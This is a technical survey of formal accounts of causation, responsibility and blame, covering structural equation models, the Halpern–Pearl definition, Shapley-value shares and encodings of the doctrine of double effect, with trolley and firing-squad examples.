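When two riflemen fire together, neither could have saved the prisoner by holding his fire, so neither counts as responsible if responsibility depends on what each could have avoided. *Structural equation models*, the most widely used framework for actual causation, handle such cases differently. They describe a story with variables instead of fluents and events, and a program can change some variables while holding others at their actual values. Researchers have also used these models to measure how responsible each person is.

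### Variables, equations and interventions

Some variables in the model are background variables, whose values come from outside it. Each of the others has an equation that computes its value from the values of other variables. If the equations contain no loops, the background values settle everything else. Hopkins and Pearl write the firing squad like this, with the variable names spelled out:

```
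captain_signals = background
rifleman1_fires = captain_signals
rifleman2_fires = captain_signals
prisoner_dies   = rifleman1_fires or rifleman2_fires
```

The right side of each equation determines the left side, but not the reverse. For example, the signal determines whether the riflemen fire, but changing whether they fire would not change the signal.

An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value. To find out what would have happened if the first rifleman had not fired, a program replaces the second line with `rifleman1_fires = false`, without having to model why he didn't fire, and recomputes the rest. The captain still signals, the second rifleman still fires, and the prisoner still dies.

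### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation for these models in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the 2015 version, a set of facts X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts in X are true and the outcome occurs.
2. If one changes the facts in X and holds some (possibly empty) set of other variables at their real values, the outcome does not occur.
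3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If X contains several facts, each is *part of a cause*. A single act that passes the but-for test is always a cause, because no other variable has to be held fixed.

The equations for Suzy and Billy given earlier, under which his rock can hit only if hers doesn't, show how this works when both children throw:

| | Real story | Suzy doesn't throw | Suzy doesn't throw, and "Billy hits" keeps its real value |
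|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws | Yes | No | No |
| Billy throws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy hits | Yes | No | No |
| Billy hits | No | Yes | No |
| Bottle shatters | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle column shows the but-for test, under which Suzy's throw is not a cause. In the last column, her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does, even when other variables are held at their actual values.

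The result depends on including the two variables for hits. In a simpler model, where the bottle shatters if either child throws, neither throw alone is a cause, but the two together are one. The definition treats the two riflemen the same way.

The older versions let the program set the other variables to values they never had. Halpern describes a case in which one person loads a gun for a second, who doesn't fire it, while a third loads his own gun and kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun counts as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second person had fired and the third had not. The 2005 and 2015 versions avoid this result.

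They differ, however, on another of Halpern's examples, in which company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Causes, 2015 version | Causes, older versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company | Each company |
| 80 kg | A only | A, and also B if A could have dumped an amount between 21 and 79 kg |
| 50 kg | The two companies together | Each company |

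In the 80 kg case, Halpern says that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause. He doubts that this should depend on how much A could have dumped and suggests dealing with the case through degrees of responsibility and blame.

### Conditions, changes and omissions

Pearl helped to create this framework, but he and Hopkins also argued that it is too limited to describe actual causation. Hopkins and Pearl object that it represents everything as the value of a variable, whether it is a lasting condition, a sudden change, an act or a failure to act. They compare two stories. In the first, a man blows out a candle that had five minutes of wax left. In the second, a man sets an alarm clock, and his wife, who was going to set it for the same time, finds it set and leaves it alone. The equations have the same form:

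```
wax_runs_out = not man_blows_out
room_dark    = man_blows_out or wax_runs_out

wife_sets    = not man_sets
alarm_rings  = man_sets or wife_sets
```

Most people would say that the man caused the alarm to ring, but not that blowing out the candle caused the room to be dark an hour later. No definition based only on the equations can give both answers. The 2015 version counts both acts as causes, because it allows "the wife sets it" and "the wax runs out" to be held at their actual value, false. Hopkins and Pearl attribute the difference to the kind of outcome. Ringing is a change, while darkness is a lasting condition, and people apply a stricter but-for test to lasting conditions.

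In their example about omissions, two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. A bystander could have jumped in front of the first bullet but did not.

```
man_dies = (bystander_stays_back and assassin1_shoots) or assassin2_shoots
```

The first assassin and the bystander play the same role in this equation, so the definition cannot distinguish between them. In the 2015 version, each is part of a cause that also includes the second assassin's shot.

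The event calculus has the missing vocabulary, since it separates fluents from events, and the 2018 model treats omissions as a special kind of event. But these distinctions alone don't produce the intuitive verdicts. Under the NESS definition of Sarmiento and colleagues, blowing out the candle is a direct cause of the darkness an hour later, because it made "the room is dark" true and the room stayed dark.

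The check for counterfactual validity by Berreby and colleagues does separate the two stories. If the man leaves the candle alone, the wax runs out automatically and the room is dark anyway. If he leaves the alarm alone, under the check his wife can't take the new opportunity to set it, so it never rings. But the check separates the stories because one backup is automatic and the other is a choice, which is not the distinction Hopkins and Pearl had in mind. If the clock had set itself as a backup, the check would give the same result for both stories.

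### States that the equations forbid

Sarmiento and colleagues object to the last column of the table about Suzy and Billy. There, Billy throws accurately and nothing gets in the way, yet his rock does not hit the bottle, which is impossible under the model's own equations. They quote a 2018 remark in which Halpern admits that by fixing the variable for Billy's hit he is "sort of violating the way the world works". They also point out that versions of the definition differ in what a program may hold fixed, and they compare choosing between them to a policy choice.

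Every intervention overrides an equation, so that can't be the whole problem. Even the but-for test overrides whatever led Suzy to throw. But a story in which a child decides differently is easier to accept than one in which a well-aimed rock misses for no reason. The definition also needs the impossible state. If the program had to reject it, the bottle would survive only if neither child threw, so the two throws would form a single cause and preemption would look like overdetermination again.

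Holding variables fixed can also give a wrong answer. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin who wants the bodyguard to look good then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. The man survives. If one holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the man dies, so the bodyguard's act counts as a cause of the man's survival, even though the man was in no danger until the bodyguard acted.

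Halpern deals with this case by ranking courses of events by how normal they are. An alternative course of events then counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one, which rules out one where the assassin acts against his own plan. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* had already added such defaults to repair an earlier version of the definition. The same idea could separate the bystander from the assassin, since people don't normally jump in front of bullets. But judgments about what is normal often depend on what people ought to do, so a causal model that uses them is no longer the purely factual one that Sarmiento and colleagues wanted.

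### Adding time

The equations for Suzy and Billy seem to fix in advance whose rock arrives first. Halpern replies that background variables can settle the order, or that each variable can have a time index, as in "the bottle is shattered at time 3", without changing anything essential in the analysis. Time indexes also answer part of the complaint about conditions and changes, because "the candle goes out at minute 1" then means that it is lit at minute 0 and unlit at minute 1.

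This makes the model much larger. The trolley world described earlier has 42 fluents and 64 events, so it would need 106 variables for each time point, or 636 for times 0 to 5. Most of the equations for fluents would only state that something stays as it was, which the event calculus covers with one rule of inertia. Hopkins and Pearl also complain that structural models have no general rules about objects, such as "a rock that hits a bottle breaks it". The modeller has to write a separate equation for every rock and every moment, or generate the equations from a richer language. More variables also make causes harder to find, because there are more sets of variables that one might hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

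Time indexes do not settle the candle case either. Suppose the modeller uses one variable per minute for whether the candle is lit, and an equation that makes it unlit at minute 5 in any case. The man then causes the darkness at minute 1 but not at minute 60, as intuition suggests. But if the modeller adds a variable for the wax running out, the program can hold it at its real value, false. The candle then burns for an hour in the alternative scenario, which makes the man a cause of the darkness at minute 60 too. To get the intuitive answer in both stories, the modeller has to include a variable for the wife and leave out the one for the wax, but the definition contains no rule that requires this choice.

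Time indexes don't help at all with omissions, since "the bystander stays back at time 3" is still just the value of a variable.

### Degrees of responsibility

In all these versions, a fact either belongs to a cause or does not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how much an act mattered. If the act is a cause, its *degree of responsibility* is

```
1 / (k + 1)
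```

where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on the act. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0.

| Act | Changes needed (k) | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| A vote for the winner in a 6–5 election | 0 | 1 |
| One of two simultaneous fatal shots | 1 | 1/2 |
| A vote for the winner in an 11–0 election | 5 | 1/6 |
| A vote for the winner in a 1001–0 election | 500 | 1/501 |

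In the 11–0 election, five other voters must change sides, making it 6–5, before a single voter's choice decides the result. Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to look for weak points. A component has degree 1 for a system's working if its failure alone stops the system.

Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the dispute about forbidden states. If the program may hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, her throw is decisive without any changes and has degree 1. If it may not, it must change Billy's throw, and her degree falls to 1/2, although Billy's is still 0. In the second case, Suzy's degree is lower because someone else was about to do the same thing, an excuse that Berreby and colleagues reject in the case of the gang murderer.

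The measure counts how many variables change, not how much each one changes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, which he may split, and another controls a single vote. If both support the winner, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because splitting the 1,000 votes evenly changes only one variable and would make the single vote decisive.

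The 2001 definition of cause, on which Chockler and Halpern built the measure, gives more troubling results. The person who loaded the gun that nobody fired gets degree 1/3, since two changes would have made the loading decisive. Halpern also discusses an election in which 17 people vote for candidate A, two for B and none for C. The older definitions count B's two supporters as causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's supporters had switched to C, one of B's supporters could have produced a tie by also switching to C. Each of B's supporters therefore gets degree 1/9 for a result they voted against, nearly as much as the 1/8 that each of A's supporters gets. Under the 2015 definition, B's supporters are not causes, so a measure based on it could give them 0.

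Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. The winning voters' degrees sum to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election. A varying total makes sense for comparing elections, but it makes the degrees unsuitable for dividing a bill among polluters. Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations an agent considered possible before acting.

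### Dividing responsibility into shares

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, divide responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a standard way of splitting a joint gain or cost. Suppose the people involved join a group one at a time. A person's share of responsibility is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which the group first becomes able to avoid the harm when that person joins.

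In one of their examples, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each bystander can save one. The first helps. The second and third do not, and would not have done so in any case. The fourth does not help either, but would have helped if the third had.

Given this behaviour, the third bystander could have saved everyone alone, because the fourth would then have helped too. The second and fourth could have done it together. The first already helped and adds nothing to any group, so it is enough to consider the other three:

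| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the group able to save everyone |
|---|---|
| Second, third, fourth | Third |
| Second, fourth, third | Fourth |
| Third, second, fourth | Third |
| Third, fourth, second | Third |
| Fourth, second, third | Second |
| Fourth, third, second | Third |

The third bystander's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each. If the fourth would have ignored the third's example, any two of the three would have been needed, and each would get 1/3.

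Baier and colleagues also translate Chockler and Halpern's measure into their own terms, as 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible group a person belongs to. This gives the third bystander 1, and the second and fourth 1/2 each. Unlike the Shapley value, it does not depend on how many such groups a person belongs to.

They prove that their test of whether a group could have avoided the harm, given how everyone else behaves, amounts to a but-for test for groups. It therefore handles overdetermination but not preemption. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, only the two of them together could have saved it, so each gets 1/2, even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

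Baier and colleagues defend this result. They want to base responsibility only on decisions, and nobody decided that Billy's rock would miss the bottle. They compare two assassins who shoot the same person, each unaware of the other. They would hold both responsible, even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first. This is persuasive as a judgment of the assassins' choices, since both tried to kill, but less so as a rule for compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the law holds only the first of two such wrongdoers liable for the harm.

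*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* extends Shapley shares to actions with uncertain results. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, and neither brakes. The first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. To calculate the shares, one lets some cars keep their actual choice and assumes that the others do their best to avoid a crash:

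| Cars that keep their choice not to brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

If the first car joins before the second, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6. If it joins after, it raises it from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average of these two increases:

```
first car:   (0.48 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.64
second car:  (0.08 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.24
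```

The first car gets the larger share because its braking would have been more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both had braked, and neither car is responsible for it.

These shares measure how much the cars' choices raised the risk, and they stay the same whether or not a crash follows. Suppose the first car brakes but slides, the second doesn't brake, and they crash. The choices raised the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2, so the second car's share is 0.08 and the first car's is 0. It seems right that only the second car is responsible, but a court dividing the repair costs would need to rescale the shares to add up to 1.

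### When nobody is responsible

Shapley shares take groups into account, so they assign a responsible party to almost every avoidable harm. *Higher-Order Responsibility* uses a stricter standard, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed alone that the harm would not occur. A harm for which nobody meets this standard leaves a *responsibility gap*, and such gaps are common even when the harm was avoidable.

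In the paper's example, two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river will kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump its pollutant. So nobody is responsible for the dead fish, whether one factory dumps or both do.

The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn and B sees what A has done:

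| A dumps | B dumps | Fish | Who could have guaranteed their survival | Who could have guaranteed that there would be no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Live | | |
| No | Yes | Die | B | |
| Yes | No | Die | Nobody | A |
| Yes | Yes | Die | Nobody | A |

Traffic rules reduce responsibility gaps in the same way. A "give way" sign sets the order of the drivers' decisions, so that a particular driver is responsible if they collide.

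The last column shows *second-order responsibility*, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible. If A had not dumped, B would have been responsible for any dead fish. Adding a third factory, C, which also has 20 kg and decides last, creates a gap at the second order too. If A dumps, neither B nor C can save the fish or prevent the gap, and A has third-order responsibility.

The paper proves that when n agents each decide once, in sequence, and a harmless outcome is possible, n orders are always enough. The last agent is responsible for any harm it could still have avoided, so whether a case falls into the first gap depends only on the earlier agents' choices. By the same reasoning, whether it falls into the second gap doesn't depend on the last two agents' choices, and each further order excludes one more agent until none are left. Fewer orders are sometimes enough, but deciding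 whether a given number is enough becomes harder as that number grows.

The usual alternative is to hold groups responsible. If A refrains and then B and C both dump, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C, and each can blame the other. Second-order responsibility, by contrast, falls on B alone.

In the two-factory case, however, the gap comes from the strict standard and not from doubt about who killed the fish. If A dumps and B does not, A's waste is the only waste in the river. A's dumping counts as a cause under the but-for test, the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition, so it seems odd to hold A responsible only for leaving nobody accountable. The idea fits better when nobody's act caused the harm directly. For example, if a conference submission goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned a reviewer, no reviewer has failed in a duty, but the chair is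 responsible for there being no one to blame.

### Turning equations into games

Structural equations describe how things normally depend on each other, while games describe what agents could do. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, give a method for building a game from any structural model without loops. Their example is a car that a driver controls jointly with a driving assistant, which gets signals from an obstacle detector:

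```
driver_keeps_going    = not obstacle or not driver_attentive
detector_signals      = obstacle
assistant_keeps_going = driver_keeps_going and not detector_signals
collision             = obstacle and driver_keeps_going
                        and assistant_keeps_going
```

The modeller decides which variables belong to agents, here the driver, the detector and the assistant. The possible values of an agent's variable become its moves, and a move overrides the agent's equation, just as an intervention does. Agents move in the order in which their variables depend on each other, so the driver and the detector move first and the assistant second. Each agent's default strategy is to follow its equation, given the earlier moves.

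Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. The detector signals, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The signal is a but-for cause of this good outcome. In the game, the detector could have brought about a collision by not signalling, if the others followed their equations. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that, in general, if a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group had a strategy to avoid that outcome while everyone else followed their equations. This condition is close to the passive responsibility that Karimian and colleagues define for groups.

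The theorem also states the converse, but this holds only for groups with no superfluous members. For example, the driver and the detector together could also have brought about a collision, if the detector had stayed silent and the driver had carried on as before. But their choices together are not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because the detector's signal is enough by itself.

A second theorem covers causes that depend on holding other variables fixed. If agents control all of those variables, then they and the agents behind the cause could together have avoided the outcome. The theorem doesn't apply to Suzy's throw, because the variable held fixed there is whether Billy's rock hits, which is not any agent's move. Her throw matches a strategy only if the game is built from a model in which Billy's rock is certain to miss, and this makes the forbidden state a rule of the game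 again.

The method makes it easier to see that an equation for a person's behaviour in a structural model assumes what that person would have done in circumstances that never arose. The equation for the driver, for instance, implies that he would have braked if he had been paying attention. An investigator would need evidence for that, just as they would for the second killer's plan to serve the poisoned drink.

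## From causal record to moral verdict: intention, knowledge and risk

A causal record contains no moral terms, so a program needs further rules to reach a verdict on an act. In 2015, Berreby and colleagues took theirs from the doctrine of double effect. It covers acts with both a good and a bad effect, and permits them on four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or morally indifferent.
2. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
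3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

The doctrine of double effect has some support in psychology. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites a study in which many people made choices consistent with the doctrine, whatever their ethical views and backgrounds.

### Double effect in rules

To apply these conditions, a program must know which events are harmful. Berreby and colleagues represent rights as a special kind of fluent. An event is *undesirable* if one of its effects ends a right, *desirable* if one establishes a right, and *indifferent* if it does neither. In the trolley story the right is to be alive, so a crash that kills someone is undesirable. Throwing the switch is indifferent because it directly affects only the train's position.

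The second and third conditions share one set of rules, because Berreby and colleagues hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. Two of these rules, slightly simplified, are:

```
impermissible(A) <- consequence(A, E1), consequence(E1, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), desirable(E2).
impermissible(A) <- consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
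```

The first rule bars an act that causes a harm which leads to something good, and the second bars an act that causes a harm which prevents another harm. The trolley cases need only the second rule, since the only good outcome in them is that deaths are prevented.

| | *Switch* | *Push* |
|---|---|---|
| Is the act itself harmful? | No | No |
| What harm does it cause? | The crash with the man on the side track | The crash with the onlooker |
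| Does that harm prevent the crash with the five? | No, throwing the switch does | Yes |
| Deaths caused and avoided | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

Pushing an onlooker off a bridge counts as harmless in itself because its only direct effect is to put that person on the track. Berreby and colleagues defend this by saying that a push, unlike theft or lying, is not wrong by nature. If the programmer swaps the groups, so that throwing the switch kills five people to save one, the fourth condition rules out throwing the switch.

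The rules have gaps that the two published cases do not reveal. Two more rules about means deal with acts that prevent a good event, such as cancelling one patient's operation to free the surgeon for five others. These rules can never apply because they require the prevented event to have had consequences or prevented something else. In this model, a prevented event does not occur, and only events that occur can have consequences or prevent anything.

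The fourth condition compares good and bad events in pairs instead of adding them up. If an act kills two people in one event and saves five in another, it is permissible because two is less than five. But if the same act also saves one more person in a separate event, the program compares that rescue with the two deaths and classifies the act as impermissible, even though it now saves six people.

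An act that does only harm can pass all the doctrine's rules, because the rules about consequences apply only when the act also has a good effect. Throwing the switch when the main track is empty, for example, kills a man and saves no one. Berreby and colleagues later remark that the doctrine does not cover purely harmful acts and needs another principle alongside it.

### The loop

The 2015 rules also give a verdict on the loop track, where the side track rejoins the main one ahead of the workmen. The programmer changes one fact, so that a train leaving side section 3 arrives on main section 3:

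```
effect(run(train, side(3)), on(train, main(3))).
```

The man is still on side section 3 and the workmen are still on main section 4. If the agent throws the switch, the verdict follows in four steps:

1. The train reaches side section 3 and hits the man. The crash kills him and ends the fluent "the train is on side section 3".
2. A train on that section would have continued to main section 3 and then to main section 4. The crash therefore removes a precondition of the crash with the workmen.
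3. The workmen are on section 4 throughout, and the train never hits them. By the prevention rules, the first crash prevents the second.
4. Both crashes are undesirable, so the act is impermissible.

This matches the judgment Mikhail found common. The programmer added a piece of track without changing the moral rules, which is the division of labour Berreby and colleagues wanted.

Opinion on such cases is less settled than the verdict suggests. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, most philosophers and the respondents in some surveys accept certain acts that use harm as a means, including one in which the agent throws a switch. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a *doctrine of triple effect* for these acts, which permits harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. A program that treats every means as intended cannot represent this doctrine.

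The verdict also depends on how finely the programmer divides events. On the loop, as in *push*, the man's body stops the train, not his death. The model describes the collision as one event that both stops the train and kills him. A more careful programmer might use one event for the train striking the man and stopping, and a second for the man dying of his injuries. The death is still undesirable, but it no longer prevents the crash with the workmen. The impact does that, and if life is the only right in the model, the impact is not undesirable. No rule then applies, and pushing the onlooker becomes permissible. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Here the programmer can avoid it by adding a right not to suffer injury, which makes the impact itself undesirable.

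### Several theories, one record

In 2017, Berreby and colleagues turned this design into a general framework with four parts:

| Part | What it works out |
|---|---|
| Action model | Which events occur and which fluents hold |
| Causal model | Which events are consequences of which |
| Model of the Good | How good or bad each event is |
| Model of the Right | Which acts are permissible |

The first two contain no ethics. A programmer can therefore apply several moral theories to one causal record, or keep a theory and change what counts as good.

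The paper's example is a doctor who must give the same experimental treatment to 100 patients with a harrowing disease:

| Treatment | Cured | Die | Unchanged | Cured minus dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Of the 50 patients whom Gamma cures, 30 survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. Eight theories of the Right judge the three treatments, first with helpfulness as the good and then with respect for the right to life:

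| Theory | Permits, if helpfulness is the good | Permits, if respecting the right to life is the good |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | All | All |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits must outweigh costs | Beta, Gamma | All |
| Act utilitarianism (best total result) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism (the general rule must do more good than harm) | All | All |
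| A code that forbids killing | None | None |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Double effect rules out Gamma in both columns because the deaths supply the organs. When helpfulness is the good, it also rules out Alpha, which does more harm than good. This version adds up all the good and bad effects, so it avoids the problem with comparing pairs. But the printed rule refers to the cost-benefit test by a name that no other rule uses, so Alpha would pass. The published verdict shows that the program used to produce it had the right name.

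The utilitarian switches from Gamma to Alpha because of an odd definition of the good. Any event that involves people and violates no right counts as good, so Alpha gets credit for the 65 patients it leaves ill. The resulting scores are 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia from 2018, drops this definition and counts an event as good only if it restores what a right protects.

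The French version also models the trolley problem, with two people on the side track instead of one. Act utilitarianism prefers pushing the onlooker, which kills one person, to throwing the switch, which kills two. Double effect gives the opposite verdict, and a ban on killing rules out both. To get this result, the French version had to restore the rule about harms that prevent other harms, which the 2017 encoding of double effect lacks.

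Another test in the French version adds respect for the dead as a second value, with the same weight as helpfulness. Only Gamma violates it, through the transplants, and Gamma's total falls from 20 to −10. Although Beta's effects are unchanged, act utilitarianism now permits it as the best remaining option, and rule utilitarianism now forbids it. The rule-utilitarian verdict changes because Beta and Gamma fall under the same general rule in this version, and their combined total is −5.

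Rules can also fail to capture the theory they translate. Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as a means. In the 2017 encoding, an act is impermissible if it leads to an event that involves people and is not the act's aim, whether or not anyone is used as a means. This rule bars every treatment that leaves someone uncured, since nobody aimed at that outcome. But it permits a murder that affects only the victim, because the death is the murderer's aim. Berreby and colleagues describe their rules as one of many possible translations, and the framework makes such a rule easy to replace.

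### What the causal record leaves out

The Kantian rule is the only one of the eight that refers to an aim, and the programmer has to supply it. The others use only events and their effects. Three people who throw a switch show what this omits:

- Ann throws it to save the five.
- Ben does not care about the five. He hates the man on the side track and throws the switch to kill him.
- Cara throws it on the loop track, but she does not know that the side track rejoins the main one. She expects the train to miss the workmen altogether.

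Ann's and Ben's acts have identical causal records, so the rules permit both. They forbid Cara's act because the crash with the man did prevent the other crash. But she had no idea it would, and from her point of view she did the same as Ann.

Mental states are central to psychological theories of blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes three such theories, by Weiner, Shaver, and Malle and colleagues, which all combine causality with mental states, control and mitigating circumstances. On these accounts, an agent can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being to blame.

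Berreby and colleagues accept part of this. They say the conditions about means and intention are equivalent for a program "unless intentions are explicitly modelled", and in 2017 they listed explicit intentions as future work.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that adding mental states to such programs is harder than it looks, because the underlying logic is *extensional*, meaning that one can replace a name with another name for the same thing without changing whether a statement is true. This works for trains and tracks, but not for beliefs. If the man on the side track is the mayor, a train that hits the man hits the mayor. But Ann can know that there is a man on the track without knowing that the mayor is there. A program that treats "knows" as an ordinary relation will wrongly infer that she knows both.

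### Writing intentions into the logic

Their alternative is the *deontic cognitive event calculus*. It keeps the event calculus for describing what happens and adds operators for what agents know, believe, desire, intend and ought to do. For example, `K(a, t, p)` means that agent `a` knows at time `t` that `p` is true. The program that searches for proofs in this logic temporarily treats each such statement as a single block so that it cannot substitute names inside the statement.

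An act satisfies double effect, in their version, if all of these are true:

1. The act is not forbidden.
2. Its total benefit, up to some chosen time, exceeds its harm by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also want to require that the agent would rather not have had to choose, but they leave this for later because it involves reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances.

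Intention and means are now separate conditions. Ben fails the third condition although the man's death is not a means to anything, so he and Ann get different verdicts. Cara still fails the fourth. A programmer who prefers the doctrine of triple effect can drop the fourth condition and keep the third, and Cara then passes.

To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means. In *push*, the train kills the five once the onlooker is removed, so his death was a means. The five in *switch* are still safe without the man on the side track, so his death was a side effect.

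Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. It can also go wrong when the victim helped in some way other than by dying. For example, the man on the side track might be the engineer who switched on the power that the lever needs. If the program deletes every statement about him, the lever no longer works and the five die. The definition therefore counts his death as a means of saving them, although it contributed nothing. The 2015 rules avoid this mistake because they trace what each event caused.

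Two of the printed formulas also contain errors. Read literally, the formula for the first condition permits forbidden acts, and the one for means keeps the statements it should delete, though the surrounding explanations make the intended meaning clear. A more basic limit is that the verdict "permissible under double effect" lies outside the logic. The program can prove that an act satisfies the doctrine, but it cannot represent one agent's knowledge that another agent's act does. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that researchers have used the calculus for several versions of double effect, for weakness of will and for virtue ethics.

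Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel chose a simpler method for HERA, a program for robots that make moral decisions. The programmer writes structural equations, gives each outcome a value, and lists the outcomes that the agent intends. HERA then checks the act against the principle of double effect or another moral principle. This method also distinguishes Ann from Ben, but only because the programmer has entered what each intends.

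### Working out intentions from preferences

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner try to derive intentions instead. On their definition, roughly, an agent who performs an act intends an outcome if the agent would not have performed the act had it made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume that agents choose the act with the highest expected value for them. The model therefore includes the agent's preferences and beliefs as well as the structural equations.

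The two versions of the switch differ in one equation:

```
switch:   man_dies = pull      five_die = not pull
loop:     man_dies = pull      five_die = not man_dies
```

To test whether Ann intends the man's death in *switch*, we can suppose that he will die whatever she does. She still has a reason to pull the lever, because the five will die too if she leaves it alone. She therefore does not intend his death. If instead the five would survive whatever she did, pulling the lever would only kill a man, so she would leave it alone. She therefore intends to save the five.

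The first test gives a different result for the loop. If the man will die whatever Ann does, his death saves the five, and she has no reason to pull the lever. She therefore intends his death, which fits the harsher judgment people commonly make about the loop.

The definition also handles Ben and Cara. If the man were going to die anyway, Ben would not use the lever, so he intends the death. Cara does not intend the death, because the test uses her beliefs rather than the real track, and she believes the equations for *switch*.

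The problem of closeness returns, however, if the modeller uses separate variables for the impact and the death, and makes the survival of the five depend on the impact. If the man's death is certain whatever Ann does, but the train will hit him only if she pulls the lever, she still has a reason to pull it. By this test she intends that the train hit him, but not that he die. Splitting the collision changed the verdict in the same way under the 2015 rules.

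The method replaces a list of intentions with a list of preferences. An investigator still needs evidence for the preferences, but they are easier to check because they also affect what the agent does in other situations.

### How much to blame

Even an agent who intended no harm can be to blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a *degree of blameworthiness* from two quantities. One is how much more likely the agent thought the outcome would be after the chosen act than after an alternative, with 0 as the minimum. The other is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent:

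```
blameworthiness = increase in probability × (N − extra cost) / N
```

If the alternative costs no more than the chosen act, the extra cost is 0. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. The program calculates a result for every alternative and takes the highest.

In one of their examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1. If Bob's life counts as a cost of 9 and N is 10, his blameworthiness is 0.1. If N is 90, it is 0.9. The formula includes cost, but the modeller has to decide how much it should count by choosing N.

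Blameworthiness is always for a particular outcome. In another example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths, but is blameworthy for the sixth to degree 0.8 if pulling the lever has no drawbacks. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) adopts these definitions for models learned from data.

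The older *degree of blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considers possible. Suppose ten riflemen fire at a prisoner and he dies. Each knows beforehand that only one rifle is loaded, but not which one. The rifleman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Before firing, each thinks there is a one in ten chance that his is the loaded rifle, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10:

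```
1/10 × 1  +  9/10 × 0  =  1/10
```

The two measures agree here but differ when more rifles are loaded. In the table, each rifleman is sure that the other nine will fire, and he would lose nothing by holding his fire.

| Loaded rifles | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0 |

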